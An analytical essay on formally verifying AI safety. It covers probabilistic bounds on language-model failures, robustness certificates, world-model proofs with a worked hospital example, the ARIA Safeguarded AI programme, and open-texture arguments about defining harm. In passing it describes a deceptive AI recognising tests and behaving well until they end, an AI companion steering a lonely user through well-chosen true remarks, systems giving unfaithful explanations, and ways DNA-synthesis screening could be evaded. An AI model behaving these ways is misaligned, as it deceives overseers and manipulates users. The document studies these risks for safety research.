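*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes limits on the chance that a language model's response fails a check, by exploring the tree of possible responses. Running the model once on an unfinished response gives the probability of every possible next token. A separate program, the *oracle*, marks each finished response as passing or failing. Suppose that so far the passing responses have a total probability of 0.70, the failing ones 0.05 and the unfinished ones 0.25. However the unfinished ones end, the model passes with a probability between 0.70 and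 0.95, so its chance of failure is at most 0.30. This limit is a *sound bound*, meaning that the true probability of failure, within the model used, never exceeds it.

The search always extends the most probable unfinished response. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can resolve everything above a given probability with fewer runs of the model. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. A prompt is "risky" if its chance of failure exceeds a chosen threshold, and the method certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget.

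Certifying that a prompt is safe can be much harder. To show that the chance of failure is below one in a million, the search has to find passing responses with a total probability above 99.9999 per cent. This may be feasible when the answer is a single word, but it is harder for a discharge letter, which has an enormous number of plausible wordings, each with a tiny probability.

Sampling has the opposite weakness, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues explain in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026). If n samples contain no harmful response, the standard 99 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from zero to 1 − 0.005^(1/n). After 1,000 harmless samples, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 190, and the lower limit of zero is uninformative.

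Their own algorithm raises the lower limit. It steers the model towards harmful responses and adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to the ones it finds. The steering depends on a guess about which direction in the model's internal numbers corresponds to harm. A bad guess weakens the limit but doesn't invalidate it, because each harmful response found still counts at its true probability. Wadhwa and colleagues object that a limit of this kind can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

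These results are consistent with Hatfield-Dodds's view that such models are too large to verify, since both methods run the model rather than reason about its parameters. They can do this because X contains a single prompt. The certificate gives no information about any other prompt, even one that differs only by an added comma.

Wadhwa and colleagues partly make up for this by drawing prompts at random from a stated collection of adversarial instructions. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the collection is risky, for every model and task they tried. This figure is alarming and useful, but a reassuring one would be less useful because an attacker can use prompts from outside the collection.

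Proofs over a continuous range of inputs exist only for much smaller models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closest to such a proof for a recognisable language model. It tests whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same next token when the numbers that represent the prompt shift slightly. With a shift of at most 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. These certificates are well-tested estimates rather than proofs, because they depend on a safety factor that the researchers adjusted by testing. A factor of 1.5 certified 54 per cent of the samples, but random testing contradicted some of those certificates, so the researchers raised the factor to 2.

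### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

The methods described so far either treat the network as a formula and compute bounds on it, or run it without examining how it works. In 2024, Gross and colleagues proposed basing proofs on an explanation of how the network works. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest number from a short list. If the list has four numbers and each can take 64 values, there are about 16.8 million possible lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs.

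Suppose one part of the network directs attention to the largest number and another part copies whatever number gets the attention. A proof can then bound the errors of each part separately, which takes far fewer steps than checking every list. Unlike the other theorems, the resulting one guarantees a minimum accuracy over all of X and permits some mistakes. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

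An explanation of a network leaves out the small, apparently patternless variation in its trained weights. A short proof has to assume the worst about all of this variation, and these worst cases add up from one step to the next. Later in 2024, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to networks that learn to combine permutations of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input, and for 45 per cent of the networks it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. The saving is modest, and the problem has only 14,400 inputs. Still, this line of work would benefit more than any other from progress in understanding large models. Nobody yet has an explanation of a large language model that is anywhere near complete enough for such a proof.

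### When the proved sets are the wrong sets

Even if a verifier could settle any claim about any network in a second, the user would still have to write down X and Y.

For images, the usual X is a ball of small pixel changes, which poorly describes the set of images that look the same. Moving a picture one pixel to the left leaves it looking identical to a person, but changes the colour values along every sharp edge by far more than 2/255, so the moved picture lies outside the ball and the theorem does not cover it. Each theorem is also about only one photograph. The photographs that a car's camera will take tomorrow are not in the test set, and most lie outside every verified ball. The certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent is calculated from proofs about individual test images, and it is a good statistical estimate, but not a proof, of how often the network would be robust on new images of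 the same kind.

Researchers have tried to make the input set X more relevant. One group of problems in the 2026 contest defines X by the movement of a camera in a room. The winner settled 99 of these 100 problems, but the permitted movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another group puts a second network in front of the classifier to generate slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and X is a range of settings for that generator. Six tools settled all 72 of these problems. The resulting theorems cover only the slanted digits that the generator produces, so their value depends on whether those digits resemble people's slanted handwriting.

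The gap between what is proved and the safety concern is wider for text. The safeNLP networks are meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, and when someone asks it a risky medical question. The designers took a sentence, produced variants with typing errors, swapped words and paraphrases, and used a separate language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. X is the smallest box that contains all those lists. The verifier then either proves that the classifier gives every point in the box the same class or finds a point where it does not.

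The box is a poor match for the meaning of the sentence. It contains points that no sentence produces, so some of the 662 counterexamples that the winner found may not correspond to anything a person could type. It can also exclude paraphrases that the designers did not think of. The theorem does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

On the output side, Y would have to exclude harmful answers, and nobody has defined that set. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, which is too many to list. Nazeri and colleagues and Wadhwa and colleagues both acknowledge that their oracle stands in for a definition they don't have. The oracle can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. With a list of banned words, a model could give instructions for making a poison without using any of those words and pass every time. With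 a trained classifier, the theorem covers whatever the classifier flags, including its mistakes. A better definition of harm may or may not be possible, but making verifiers faster won't produce one.

### Specifying the whole system instead

Some researchers in formal methods accept that nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, but argue that no such definition is needed. They advise specifying what the whole system must achieve and deriving from that what the network has to do. For example, a car with automatic emergency braking must keep a minimum distance from every object, a requirement that can be written in one line because distance is a number.

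The derived specification can be much weaker than "label every object correctly". A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. Its detector may temporarily miss an object 200 metres away, and it may mistake a cyclist for a pedestrian if the car brakes for both, but it must not miss anything within the stopping distance plus a margin for reaction time. Engineers can use this to identify which of the network's errors are dangerous, and so which sets X and Y are worth the effort of a proof.

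The approach works best where the inputs and outputs are physical quantities with known limits. ACAS Xu is a good case because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds rather than camera images. The 2026 contest also included networks that predict settings for an electricity grid. Entrants had to determine whether voltages and power flows could exceed their limits by more than a stated tolerance, and the winner settled 68 of 69 cases. An engineer can see that such a property captures what people care about.

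Properties that compare two runs of a network can also have a plain engineering meaning. A new file format let the 2026 contest include such properties. One set concerned *monotonicity*, the requirement that raising an input never moves the output in the wrong direction. For ACAS Xu networks, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 claims in the set.

For a system that writes free text, the reply is of limited help. The hospital could require its agent to enter each dose in a separate numerical field, and ordinary code could compare the number with the maximum for that drug. This check would have caught the letter that recommended ten times the right dose, but not a letter that told the patient to stop taking a medicine they needed, because that danger would not appear as a number in any field.

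Even in control engineering, proving that a whole system meets a specification, rather than just the network, requires a model of the world. One set of contest problems is about whether a small flying drone controlled by a network is stable, meaning that it returns to its resting state after a disturbance. Two tools settled all 80 questions. To make this possible, the problem's designers replaced the equations of flight with a second small network trained to imitate them, so the theorems apply to a drone that flies as the second network predicts.

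## The view that outcomes can be proved relative to a world model

A proof that the hospital loses no records needs a world model, just as the proof about the drone did. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues argue that developers of powerful AI should build such models and prove their systems safe relative to them. They describe a family of approaches with three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

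Proponents of this view think tests alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous system, partly because a deceptive system might recognise the tests and behave well until the tests end.

### What each part does

In the formal definition, a world model m takes the current state and the AI's action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the AI's next observation. The AI's *policy*, π, is its rule for choosing actions. The specification assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the hospital loses a record within 30 days. The verifier computes this number or a bound on it, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permitted range.

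Without a world model, a verifier can only check claims about which outputs a network produces for given inputs, because analyzing the network can't show what, for example, a hospital's servers and staff will do with those outputs.

The definition also includes two requirements that a verifier can't check. The permitted range should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification, though it can omit everything else, and it should err on the pessimistic side where possible.

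The AI can remain a black box. It might submit each plan with a proof, and the verifier would accept only plans whose proofs hold. This avoids Hatfield-Dodds's objection that networks are too large to verify, because the proof is about the plan and the world, not the network's weights. Dalrymple and colleagues also think that a world model may be much simpler than the AI it helps to check, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. But a hospital has no official set of rules like those of chess, so engineers would have to write a world model by hand, get a language model to draft one as a program, or learn one from data.

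### A hospital with three states

A *Markov model* is a list of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Here is a very small one.

The hospital keeps two copies of its patient database. Each day, one copy fails with probability 0.01. When only one copy is left, staff restore the second with probability 0.9 a day. Meanwhile, the agent can either continue or pause its routine disk clean-ups. The last copy disappears with probability 0.01 a day if the agent continues them and 0.001 if it pauses them. Otherwise nothing changes.

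Let aₙ be the chance of losing both copies within n days when the hospital starts with two, and bₙ the chance when it starts with one. If the agent pauses its clean-ups,

aₙ = 0.99 aₙ₋₁ + 0.01 bₙ₋₁

bₙ = 0.9 aₙ₋₁ + 0.099 bₙ₋₁ + 0.001

Both chances are zero for n = 0. After one day, a₁ is still 0 and b₁ is 0.001, so a₂ is 0.00001. Repeating the calculation up to day 30 gives a₃₀ ≈ 0.00032, or 0.032 per cent. If the agent continues its clean-ups, the chance is 0.31 per cent. If the limit were 0.1 per cent, the verifier would accept the policy of pausing and reject the policy of continuing.

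A realistic model would have far too many states for this method, so a verifier may need a shortcut. Give each state a score: 0 for two copies, 0.0011 for one copy and 1 for none. If the hospital has two copies today, tomorrow's expected score is 0.01 × 0.0011 = 0.000011. If it has one, tomorrow's expected score is

0.099 × 0.0011 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.0011089

which is 0.0000089 more than today's. The expected score therefore never rises by more than 0.000011 a day, and after 30 days it is at most 0.00033. No score is negative, and the score is 1 once both copies are gone, so the chance of losing both can't exceed the expected score. This proves a bound of 0.033 per cent, only slightly above the exact answer.

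The three scores are a *certificate*. Finding good scores can be hard, but checking them takes one line of arithmetic per state. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes training neural networks to produce the scores for systems such as power grids, where nobody could write them by hand. A small trusted program would then check them. If the states form a continuous range, this check involves bounding a network's output over a range of inputs, which raises the same difficulties that the tools in the VNN-COMP contest face.

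### People, and other things without a probability

The least reliable number in the hospital model is the 0.9, because it depends on what people do. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build an accurate, easily understood model of human behaviour, since a model that good would be a general artificial intelligence. They suggest using *nondeterminism* instead, which means the model lists the actions people might take without assigning them probabilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

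| What the model assumes about staff | Chance of loss in 30 days if the agent pauses | Chance if it continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They restore the copy with probability 0.9 a day | 0.032% | 0.31% |
| They restore it with some probability between 0.5 and 0.9 a day | At most 0.055% | At most 0.54% |
| They may or may not ever restore it | At most 0.39% | At most 3.6% |

Pausing meets the 0.1 per cent limit under the first two assumptions but not under the third. Even the third allows only for neglect, so it leaves out an employee who deliberately wipes both disks. If the model allowed for every possible human action, the bound would be 100 per cent and the proof would be worthless.

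Rival models raise a similar choice. Uncertainty about them is *Bayesian* if people can say how probable they think each model is, and *Knightian* if they can't. Suppose the managers are 95 per cent sure that staff restore copies with probability 0.9 a day and think there is a 5 per cent chance that staff never do. The average risk with a pausing agent is then about 0.05 per cent, which is within the limit. If the managers don't trust those percentages, they have to plan for the worse model, where the same agent's risk is 0.39 per cent and exceeds the limit.

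### When the model itself is wrong

All of these bounds assume that the true hospital is one of those the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the risk that it isn't. Suppose the model errs with probability at most e at each step. A property proved for n steps then holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is only 37 per cent. If e = 0.000001, it is 99.9 per cent.

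For the hospital, 30 daily steps with e = 0.001 give 97.0 per cent, so the probability that the model is wrong at some point in the month could be as high as 3 per cent. That is more than 90 times the 0.032 per cent risk calculated within the model. A tighter proof would therefore make almost no difference, and the managers would do better to improve the model.

The limit e has to apply at each step even after all the earlier steps have gone well. If it is only an average over all possible runs, every run of 1,000 steps could contain exactly one error, and the 37 per cent would drop to zero. However, the formula is pessimistic in treating every error in the model as a safety failure, since many errors would be harmless.

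Finding e is harder. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below one in a million, the managers would need to observe about three million steps without an error, which would take over 8,000 years at one step a day. The future would also have to resemble those years, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. An agent that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find places where the model is too optimistic, so past error rates could be a poor guide.

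Their remedy is to keep checking the model while the system runs. In the hospital, a monitoring program could count disk failures. If the first copy failed three times in one week, which has a probability below 1 in 100,000 under the model, the program could suspend the agent and call an engineer. Switching off is not always safe. A self-driving car, for example, needs something to steer it to the side of the road, so it would have a backup controller with a shorter specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. The operator can also authorise the AI for a limited period, so that the proof covers fewer steps and someone has to renew the authorisation.

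This works for errors that can be detected before they do serious harm. If a single fire destroys both copies, no one sees evidence that the model was wrong until it is too late to save either copy.

### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds complains that a world model only moves the problem, and his complaint applies to every number in the hospital example. He would rather researchers spent the time on *threat modelling*, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

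Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that might be false. A company that tests a self-driving car over a million miles assumes that driving conditions will stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. In a world model, the assumptions are written down, so a regulator can challenge them. For example, an auditor who doubts the 0.9 can ask to see the repair logs.

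This is a good answer to the charge that world models add a new weakness, because the assumptions were there anyway. It works less well for omissions. The hospital model leaves out fire, so there is no figure for fire that an auditor could dispute. Threat modelling is how someone would notice the gap, so people who build world models need it too.

Other critics argue that science can't yet supply models of the things people fear most. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell with a reduced set of genes. A human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells. A model also needs *initial conditions*, the state of things at the start. In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, writing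 that even perfect physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from data and make cautious allowances for what remains unknown.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then the world must be predictable enough to model. This is not very convincing, because an attacker has to predict how one plan will go, whereas the verifier has to bound the consequences of every plan it approves. The attacker's knowledge may also exist only in a network's weights, where nobody can audit it.

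A stronger defence is that a model can be safe without being precise. The car in the emergency-braking example needed 25 metres to stop. If engineers aren't sure about the road surface, they can assume that the brakes work half as well and allow 50 metres. They don't need to simulate the tyres, because weaker braking always means a longer stop. Dalrymple and colleagues point to bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade in the 1870s. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent a decade without a perfect model of steel. But this method depends on knowing which assumptions are pessimistic.

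### The DNA synthesiser

DNA synthesisers build DNA to order, and many people worry that someone will use AI to design a dangerous virus and then make it with one of these machines. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed using proofs to prevent this. Hatfield-Dodds understood them to want machines that formally verify that each piece of DNA is safe for humans. He said this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

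Defenders of the proposal say it never required this. The machine would only have to refuse any sequence not on an approved list drawn up by a biosafety board. The confusion is understandable because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains two versions of the idea. One passage counts synthesisers that provably can't make "certain pathogens" among the easy early projects. A later example describes an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, using a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

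Written out, the two claims are very different:

- for every sequence s that the machine makes, s is on the approved list;
- for every sequence s that the machine makes, the probability that s leads to harm is below the limit.

The claim about the list is an artefact claim. Engineers could prove it for the machine's software with the methods DeepMind's team used on Signal, provided they can stop people from tampering with the hardware. The biology is all in drawing up the list, which no theorem covers. The claim about harm is an outcome claim, and Hatfield-Dodds is right that the science for it doesn't exist.

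Even the provable version has limits. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of 200 DNA bases (the units of the genetic code), so no list can name more than a tiny fraction of them. If the machine checks for exact matches to a list of banned sequences, changing a single base evades the check. The rule could also ban everything within a stated number of changes of a known pathogen, which is still exact, but a sequence just outside that distance might be dangerous too. A list of approved sequences blocks new ones, which are a large part of what researchers want a synthesiser for. If the approved list includes short pieces, a customer could order several and join them.

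Biology also lacks the kind of safety margin that helps with brakes. Changing a few bases can make a virus more or less dangerous, and engineers have no general rule for making conservative assumptions about such changes.

### What ARIA's programme has built

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. His successor, Ammann, says the original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

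Much of the early work was mathematical. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, many of them about ways to describe uncertain systems. One studies *supermartingale certificates*, which are closely related to the scores in the hospital example. In their basic form, the expected score must not rise at all.

Nine teams worked on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two. One planned to check AI systems that manage business processes, using PRISM, an established tool that does calculations like the hospital's on much larger models. The other wanted AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the British power grid. Grid operators had not adopted this kind of AI because it lacked safety guarantees. A third project, on the supply of medicines, interviewed more than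 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their supply chains. ARIA's published accounts up to mid-2026 don't report a proved bound on an outcome for any system in everyday use.

By then the programme had changed direction. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained why he had stopped an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. AI companies' models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and he thought ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. The money went to software tools for modelling and proof.

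ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for applications in *cyber-physical* systems, where software controls physical equipment, but let the existing projects finish. The reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, is that the plan had relied on a hypothesis ARIA considers false, namely that the most dangerous kinds of AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems whose operators use one, and anyone who can download a powerful model can run it without a gatekeeper.

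In her May 2026 plan, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations and waterworks. A theorem about a firewall would be an artefact claim, so this work needs a much less extensive world model than the power grid project did. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For scientific models of epidemics or the climate, she suggests that researchers may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct, which is similar to the critics' point about biology.

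Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reached a similar judgement about the wider field in a July 2026 statement of research priorities, which had more than 100 contributors. They support further work on quantitative guarantees, including verifiable models of how AI affects its surroundings, but conclude that current methods can't give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who had all signed the 2024 proposal, were on the statement's steering committee.

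## The view that ordinary safety words resist exact definition

The approved lists, numerical limits and trained classifiers in these theorems stand in for ordinary words such as "harm" and "safe". According to one argument from the philosophy of language, nobody can define those words exactly, because they have no complete meaning to capture.

### Vague words and open-textured words

"Tall" is a vague word. Everyone agrees that a man of 2 metres is tall and a man of 1.5 metres is not, but some heights in between are hard to call. The doubtful cases lie along a known scale, so anyone who needs a sharp boundary can draw one. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, suggest calling a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres.

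The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a different problem in 1945. Suppose someone says there is a cat next door and goes to look. The animal looks like a cat and purrs when stroked, but later it grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and past use of the word "cat" doesn't determine which. Waismann called this feature of words *open texture* because unforeseen cases can always arise that a word's meaning does not settle.

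Waismann also argued that better definitions don't remove open texture. In a passage that Shapiro and Roberts quote, he writes, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." In his day, a chemist could define gold by the characteristic lines in its spectrum. Waismann imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but also gave off a new kind of radiation. The chemist could add a clause about radiation, but that would close only the gap just found. A description can always include more detail, and nobody can write clauses about details they haven't thought of.

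Gold may be a poor example. Chemists now define it as the element with 79 protons, and many philosophers think "gold" names a *natural kind*, a category whose boundary exists in nature whether or not anyone has found it. On that view, chemists can settle whether the substance emitting the strange radiation is gold by counting its protons. Shapiro and Roberts don't take sides on natural kinds, but they find Waismann's claim intuitively right for words like "chair" and "house". "Consent" and "manipulation" seem closer to "chair" than to "gold". People drew their boundaries for their own purposes, so science is unlikely to discover where those boundaries really are.

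*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* also criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The difference matters for a specification. If the hospital's managers don't know whether a record still exists on a forgotten disk, they can search the disks. But if the record exists only in a format that no current software can read, they may know all the facts and still disagree about whether it is "lost".

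### The rule against vehicles in the park

The best-known example comes from law. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes share only some features with cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra. He argued that logic can't settle a case in the penumbra, because the deduction requires a premise about whether, for example, a toy car is a vehicle, and someone has to choose that premise. A proof checked by a proof assistant requires the same kind of premise, and whoever writes the specification has to supply it.

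Hart returned to the example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, and argued that rules for interpreting words can reduce the doubt but not end it, because they consist of general words too. Suppose the council adds a clause that defines a vehicle as "a powered machine that carries a person". The rule now clearly allows bicycles and roller skates, but if someone arrives in a motorised suit that helps her walk, the council still has to decide whether the suit carries her.

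The council could end the argument by fixing a list of features and applying it whatever happens. Hart thought this would settle future cases "in advance, but also in the dark", because legislators can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't fully decided what they want. When the council banned cars, it chose quiet over drivers' convenience. It never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so it has no settled intention about toy cars for a definition to express. Someone who writes a formal specification of "harm" makes many such choices without noticing.

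Hart described a world in which rules could settle every case in advance. Its features would be finite in number, and people would know all of them and every way they could combine. Chess is like this, and so is a computer's memory as its designer describes it. That is a large part of why a claim about a sandbox can be exact. Rowhammer showed that real memory chips can behave in ways the designer's description rules out, but it didn't raise doubt about what "address" and "byte" mean.

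Exact rules also work outside such closed worlds when one easily recognised fact outweighs nearly everything else. Hart's example is killing, which the law can forbid in advance because the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly simple to state. "Never destroy the last copy of a patient's record" is probably such a rule, but "Never upset a patient unnecessarily" is not, because whether the upset was necessary depends on almost everything else about the case.

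According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 debate, claimed that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself, even in core cases. Fuller imagined citizens who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, yet few people would think the rule was meant to keep it out. This is a relevance gap more than a case of open texture, since the word "vehicle" clearly covers the truck. But it means a specification can give the wrong result even in cases its author thought were clear.

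### Formalising "good character"

People have formalised legal rules anyway. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of a 1981 law on British citizenship into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. In their first attempt, one rule came to this:

x is a British citizen if x was born in the UK after the Act came into force, and at the time of the birth a parent of x was a British citizen or settled in the UK.

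To answer a question about a person, the program replaces each term the Act defines with simpler ones until only undefined terms remain, then asks the user for the facts. Most of these are plain matters such as a date of birth, but the undefined terms also include "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The team didn't try to define these vague terms. The program assumes that each vague condition holds and attaches it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character."

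The derivation is valid whatever "good character" means, because no step depends on the meaning. This method is also good for writing safety specifications. The hospital could prove that its agent deletes a record only after a doctor has marked the deletion "clinically appropriate". The theorem would be exact, but a doctor would have to make every hard judgement, so the hospital would lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

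Even the concrete parts took several attempts. The team learned from a later section of the Act that the program had to record when a person became a citizen. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as if it had been born there to a qualifying parent, which suggests citizenship from birth, but nobody knows exactly when such a child was born. The team used the date of discovery, which they acknowledged was an approximation. They also had to replace "x is a parent of y" with "x is a parent of y on date z", because in this Act a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, and a later marriage could make a child legitimate.

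Sergot and colleagues found fewer imprecise passages than they had expected. This is encouraging, but they had chosen an unusually self-contained law, and no court had yet ruled on it, so few unforeseen cases had come up.

Formalising a rule can also introduce new assumptions. The Act grants citizenship to the abandoned newborn "unless the contrary is shown", and the program treats the contrary as false if it can't prove it. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, describes this as assuming that whatever is unknown is false. The assumption benefits the newborn and stays close to the wording of the law. But an agent with the rule "delete a file unless someone needs it" would, under the same assumption, delete every file whose users it knows nothing about.

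Language models can now do some of this translation. In *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026), a model breaks driving goals into conditions and writes them as logical rules, which a solver then checks for contradictions. One condition is that the driver "maintains control of the vehicle and is aware of surrounding traffic". The solver can show that such a rule is consistent with the others, but the logical notation doesn't define "control" or "aware" any more exactly than the English did.

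### An exact formula for following distance

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye went further and replaced some of the open words with numbers. Their proposal, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives self-driving cars exact rules in place of instructions such as "keep a safe distance". For one car following another, the minimum gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

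or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The reaction time of the car behind is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate before it reacts. After that it brakes at b or harder. The car in front never brakes harder than B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. During the reaction time, the car behind covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop, which makes 81.5 metres in total. The car in front stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 81.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

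If the assumptions hold, the car behind can't hit the car in front, and proving this takes only school physics. But negligence law requires drivers to take reasonable care, which Hart used as an example of a standard that nobody can fully specify in advance. Reasonable care has to prevent substantial harm without sacrificing too much else, and the right balance changes if, for example, the driver is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. In the formula, whoever chose the four parameters has already fixed that balance. The table shows the effect of changing one parameter at a time. Its last column assumes cars 5 metres long, spaced at the minimum gap.

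| Assumption changed | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Reaction time is 2 seconds | 91.0 m | 750 |
| Car behind doesn't accelerate before reacting | 45.0 m | 1,440 |
| Car behind can brake at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1,740 |
| Car in front brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | 1,350 |

The two-second gap that Britain's Highway Code recommends is 40 metres at this speed. A driver who keeps that gap violates the formula in most of these rows, though few people would call that driver careless. The three researchers left the values for regulators to set, perhaps with different ones for wet or icy roads. Hart described a similar arrangement, in which a legislature requires "a safe system" of work and asks a specialist body to decide what that means in each industry.

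Regulators can't choose values for circumstances they haven't thought of. If the car in front hits a fallen tree, it decelerates at far more than 8 metres per second squared, so the 56.5 metres may not be enough.

### When the AI creates the new cases

Open texture is manageable in law because a judge can decide a new case when it comes up. When a theorem is proved before a system goes into use, there is no judge to decide how its definition applies to new cases. If the definition happens to permit something in a situation nobody foresaw, the system may do it and the theorem will still be true.

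A capable AI system could itself create new situations, which for cars arise mostly by accident, and this makes the argument from open texture much more serious. A developer might formalise "do not manipulate" as a ban on false statements and threats. An AI companion that has talked to a lonely man every evening for two years could obey that ban. But it knows which true remark will move him at which hour, and he agrees to whatever it suggests. People may disagree about whether this is manipulation or good advice from a friend. They had little reason to decide until recently, because no adviser had so much patience and such a complete memory of every conversation.

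Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, builds a general argument on cases like this. He claims that no fixed statement of values is enough to keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous, and he gives three reasons:

- Facts about what people choose don't determine what they ought to choose, so data about behaviour can't establish the right values.
- Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single scale can rank every outcome correctly.
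- A capable system changes the world it works in, so the concepts in any fixed statement will stop fitting.

Each problem has partial remedies, but Spizzirri argues that they undermine one another. For instance, richer data about people's choices would help with the first problem, but the data will record conflicts between values that have no correct resolution.

The first reason is a good argument against learning values from behaviour, but a weaker one against a written rule. A council that bans cars from a park decides on the ban rather than deriving it from data, and people can argue with that decision.

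The second reason also matters less for safety than for a complete theory of value. A specification can separate permitted actions from forbidden ones without ranking the permitted ones. Spizzirri objects that the system must still pick one action, and that picking arbitrarily gives up the claim to be aligned. He may be right, but an arbitrary choice among safe actions is still safe. His point does apply to drawing the line between permitted and forbidden actions, because that requires the same kind of balancing as reasonable care.

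His argument therefore rests mainly on the third reason, for which he gives two main examples. A system trained to be "transparent" learns to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. A system trained to get "consent" builds such rapport with users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. These dangers are realistic, but neither is really a new concept. People have long given sincere but mistaken explanations of their own behaviour, and courts have long set aside agreements obtained through undue influence, so more careful definitions could have covered both cases. The examples make it likely that fixed definitions of such words will fail somewhere, but they don't show that every fixed definition must. They also have little bearing on rules about bytes or metres, whose terms an AI system is unlikely to change.

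Spizzirri concedes that he hasn't proved that every fixed specification must fail, and he thinks fixed ones are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside. His alternative is an "open" specification that keeps changing through contact with human moral practice. He admits that critics could call this a placeholder for a solution, and that the rules for monitoring such a system might themselves become fixed.

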